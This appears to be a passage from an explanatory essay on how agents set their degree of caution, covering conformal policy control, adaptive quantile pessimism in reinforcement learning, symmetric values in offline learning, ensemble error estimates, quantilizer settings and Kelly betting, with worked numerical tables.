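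This rule assumes the worst about where the harm lies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use records of harm to be more precise. They start with a safe policy and a new policy that somebody has optimised but not tested:

1. Record what the safe policy does and how much harm follows.
2. Limit how many times more likely than the safe policy the new policy may make any action, starting with a low cap.
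3. Estimate the harm under this cap by giving more weight to records of actions that the new policy would take more often. Add one imaginary record with the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight.
4. Raise the cap and repeat the estimate until it exceeds the limit, then go back to the last cap that passed.

Suppose the safe policy did harm in 2 of 100 recorded cases, and the limit is 10 percent. If the new policy favours the two harmful actions as strongly as the cap allows, the highest cap that passes is about 3.4. If it takes them no more often than the safe policy does, the cap can be as high as about 8.9. The quantilizer's rule gives a cap of 5 in both cases.

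Prinster and colleagues point out that simply picking the boldest policy whose estimated harm looks safe favours policies whose harm happens to be underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse again. Under their method, the average harm can exceed the limit by at most an allowance that depends on how much the cap would change if one record were different.

In a simulated version of biomolecular design, more than 80 percent of an unrestricted model's proposals were soon infeasible. Limiting this share to a level above 60 percent led to slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Some caution can therefore improve performance as well as safety, although these limits were loose.

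The guarantee covers only the average rate of harm. A policy that does harm in 2 percent of common cases and 50 percent of unusual ones meets a 10 percent limit if one case in six is unusual. Prinster and colleagues also warn that the cap may need recalibrating if the mix of cases changes.

Sometimes nobody can observe the harm directly. If 80 percent of patients recover with a treatment and 60 percent recover without it, the treatment might prevent recovery in anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of them. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for such cases that keeps the worst-case harm rate within a set limit. When that limit affects the decision, the method can bring the worst-case rate exactly to the limit, so the agent is no more cautious than the limit requires.

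### By trial

An agent that can test its settings could try several and keep the best, but this may take a long time. For the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, full Kelly gives the fastest growth, but after 100 tosses a half-Kelly bettor is ahead of a full-Kelly bettor about 30 percent of the time. The expected difference in their growth reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,550 tosses.

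Buckman and colleagues warn that an offline agent can't tune α this way, because it isn't allowed to run its policies in the environment. They also consider lowering α as the dataset grows. But the size of a dataset doesn't show what it covers. Another million records of the usual drug, for example, would not help a doctor judge a new one. A sound schedule for α would need an estimate of uncertainty, and an agent with that estimate could use it directly as the penalty.

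*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) recommends that people who can run some tests start with strong pessimism and then check whether less of it gives better policies. The method of Prinster and colleagues also starts cautious and moves toward the right setting.

### Caution that changes with the evidence

An agent that keeps learning doesn't need to keep the same degree of caution. Song and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the average effect of a fixed quantile shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. But the result assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state. If caution keeps the agent away from an action, the agent gets no new data about that action and stays cautious about it.

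They therefore raise the quantile over time. A quantile below 0.5 makes the agent pessimistic, and one above 0.5 makes it optimistic. In planning round j, the quantile for an action in a given state is

max{ floor, 1 − δ r log(2j)/√j }

Here r is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, relative to the average for all states and actions. The designer chooses δ and the floor. The table uses δ = 1 and a floor of 0.2.

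| Round | Tried half as often as average | Tried an average number of times | Tried twice as often as average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The agent starts out cautious about most actions and gradually becomes optimistic, especially about those it has rarely tried. A larger δ keeps it cautious for longer, and one term in Song and colleagues' regret bound grows in proportion to δ. The bound on total regret grows with the square root of time, so the average regret per step still approaches zero.

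The schedule was tested in two kinds of environment, with 100 runs each. In RiverSwim, an agent has to swim a long way to reach a large reward. With a fixed quantile of 0.1, it stayed near the start and collected a tiny reward. In the longer version, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, while the adaptive agent reached the far end. In a version of FrozenLake, a tempting shortcut usually leads to a hole that is hard to leave. Agents with a quantile of 0.3 generally did better than those with 0.5, but agents with 0.1 could do worse than those with 0.3.

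The best fixed setting therefore depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance. In both environments, the adaptive agent had lower regret than a standard method that acts on a model drawn at random from the posterior. But the simulations were small, and the regret bound is an average over the prior, so it relies on the prior being reasonable. Song and colleagues address only the risk from poor estimates. If an action can do irreversible harm, becoming optimistic about it later doesn't make it safe to try.

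### Where the caution falls

The amount of caution can matter less than how an agent distributes it. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study agents that must act in situations they didn't meet in training. In their main example, a two-jointed robot arm reaches for the centre of a circle. During training, its shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, but during testing it can be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole arm shouldn't change the value of a movement, and they call a value function symmetric if it meets this condition.

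Their first theorem shows that an agent whose very wide neural network learns from symmetric pessimistic values will, with high probability, act optimally in the new situations. This holds however pessimistic the values are, as long as the best action stays far enough ahead of the others. The second theorem shows that, in some tasks, a mildly pessimistic agent whose values break the symmetry is certain to do worse than a far more pessimistic agent whose values respect it.

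The table shows test scores averaged over 50 runs, where the best possible score is about 1. The level of pessimism is the largest amount by which the values fall below the truth.

| Level of pessimism | Symmetric | Not symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The last figure overstates the effect on new situations, because that agent scored only 0.51 even at the four training points. Both agents did perfectly in training at a level of 1, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.68 is the fairer comparison.

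In offline learning, uneven data can break the symmetry between equivalent situations. If doctors have tried a drug on men but hardly ever on women, a penalty for thin data makes the drug look worse for women even if it works equally well for both. Weltevrede and colleagues tested two remedies on a mix of good and poor data from a single shoulder position. An ordinary agent scored 0.34, and one that also trained on rotated copies of the data scored 0.68. An agent that trained only on the original data, but received a penalty for acting differently in a situation and its rotated copy, scored 0.96. But the designers have to know the symmetry in advance, and these experiments cover only one simple task.

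### When the agent misjudges its own errors

All of these methods rely on knowing how wrong the agent might be, and an agent can be wrong about this too. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* gives the example of a bookmaker who adds a margin on each side of an estimated probability. Suppose the gamblers' own estimates are spread evenly within 15 percentage points of the truth. The paper's formulas then give these results:

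| Bookmaker's typical error | Margin | Profit, relative to the best possible without error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 100% |
| None | 7 points | 90% |
| 4 points | 5 points | 52% |
| 4 points | 7 points | 61% |

The right margin is 5 points for a bookmaker who makes no errors and 7 for one who is typically off by 4 points. Using the other's margin would cost either bookmaker about the same. Choosing between the margins is difficult because bookmakers may not know how large their own errors are.

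An agent's estimate of its own error is itself uncertain, and so is any estimate of that uncertainty, but in favourable conditions these further errors quickly become small. An agent can estimate the typical size of its errors to within about 10 percent from 50 independent forecasts if the errors are normally distributed. A bettor whose error is as large as the edge, and who misjudges that error by 10 percent, loses only about 1 percent of the best achievable growth. Estimating error this way works only if future errors resemble past ones.

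An agent can check its error estimates against results. If its 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time, its errors are nearly twice as large as it thinks, assuming they are normally distributed. A bettor who believed ν was 0.5 should then reduce the Kelly fraction from 0.8 to about 0.5. But good calibration over all forecasts isn't enough, because an agent tends to act on the ones that are too high.

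### Models that agree for the wrong reason

Many agents estimate their errors from the disagreement within an ensemble of models. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) explains that averaging k models divides the squared error by k if the models' errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if they all make the same error.

Suppose five models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The average of the five has an error variance of 0.92, but the variance among the models is about 0.1. An agent that uses the variance among the models to estimate its error will put its typical error at a third of its real size. For a bet with a true edge of 1, it would stake 91 percent of the Kelly amount when the best fraction is 52 percent.

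How an ensemble is trained can make this worse. In many methods, all the models learn from one shared target, which already includes a penalty for their disagreement. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that this penalty can turn into a bonus, which happened for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 simulated examples. It can't happen if each model learns from its own target. The two versions differed by only two lines of code, but on a set of difficult maze tasks, agents with shared targets failed completely while agents with independent targets beat the best earlier results.

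Even independently trained models can't reliably judge actions that are missing from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that an ensemble sometimes needed an extra penalty on actions outside the data, for example when it was trained only on expert behaviour.

### Using the quality of the proxy

In a 2023 post, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen objects to setting q from a harm limit, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much harm is too much. He proposes setting q from a bound on the proxy's error in normal situations, which designers can estimate by testing the proxy on data they didn't use to build it.

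For the trading program, let e be the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the value of what people do. The top fraction q of strategies has an average profit of 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed true value is

100 − 50q − e/q

The guarantee is highest at q = √(e/50). With e = 1, the best q is about 0.14 and the guarantee is 86. Reducing e to a quarter would halve the best q, so a better proxy justifies stronger optimisation.

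Rare disasters are hard to allow for in this way. In the trading example, e comes entirely from the one strategy in 1,000 that would crash the market. If the designers test 500 randomly chosen human trades, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them uses this strategy. In that case, the designers would estimate e as zero and optimise at full strength.

A cautious bound avoids this. After 500 trades without a crash, the designers can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a crash on each trade is below 0.6 percent. If they know that a crash would cost at most 1,000, e is at most about 6, which gives a q of 0.35. The true guarantee is then about 80, which is 6 below the best possible. But the designers can use this bound only if they have thought of a crash and know the most it could cost.

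Gillen acknowledges that such bounds give little information about situations that never occur in the training data. They can also be loose. He cites a bound of about 16 percent on the error of an image classifier whose estimated error was 1.8 percent. If e were overestimated by the same factor, the formula would make q about three times too large.

### Which settings fail gently

The next table shows what happens when a setting is wrong by a known factor. The bettor's best fraction is one half, and the quantilizer is the trading program with e = 1. Halving q makes a quantilizer commit twice as strongly.

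| Commitment relative to the best | Bettor's growth, as a share of the best achievable | Quantilizer's guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 19% | 49 |
| Half | 75% | 82 |
| Best | 100% | 86 |
| Double | 0% | 82 |
| Ten times | −8,000% | 29 |

The quantilizer tolerates moderate mistakes well in both directions, but the bettor does not, because the growth lost to variance rises with the square of the stake. When the mistake is large, too much boldness is worse than too much caution for both, because an overcautious agent at worst falls back on its default, which is acceptable in both examples.

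Pessimism levels and uncertainty sets can fail more abruptly because they often determine which option an agent takes. In the risky decision, lowering the smallest plausible success probability from 0.84 to 0.83 changed the robust agent's choice. A compromise can fail too. With a hundred poorly measured options, an agent that subtracted one standard error still chose a worthless option 90 percent of the time. A larger uncertainty set can also make an agent bolder, as it did for the gambler who planned for a very bad coin.
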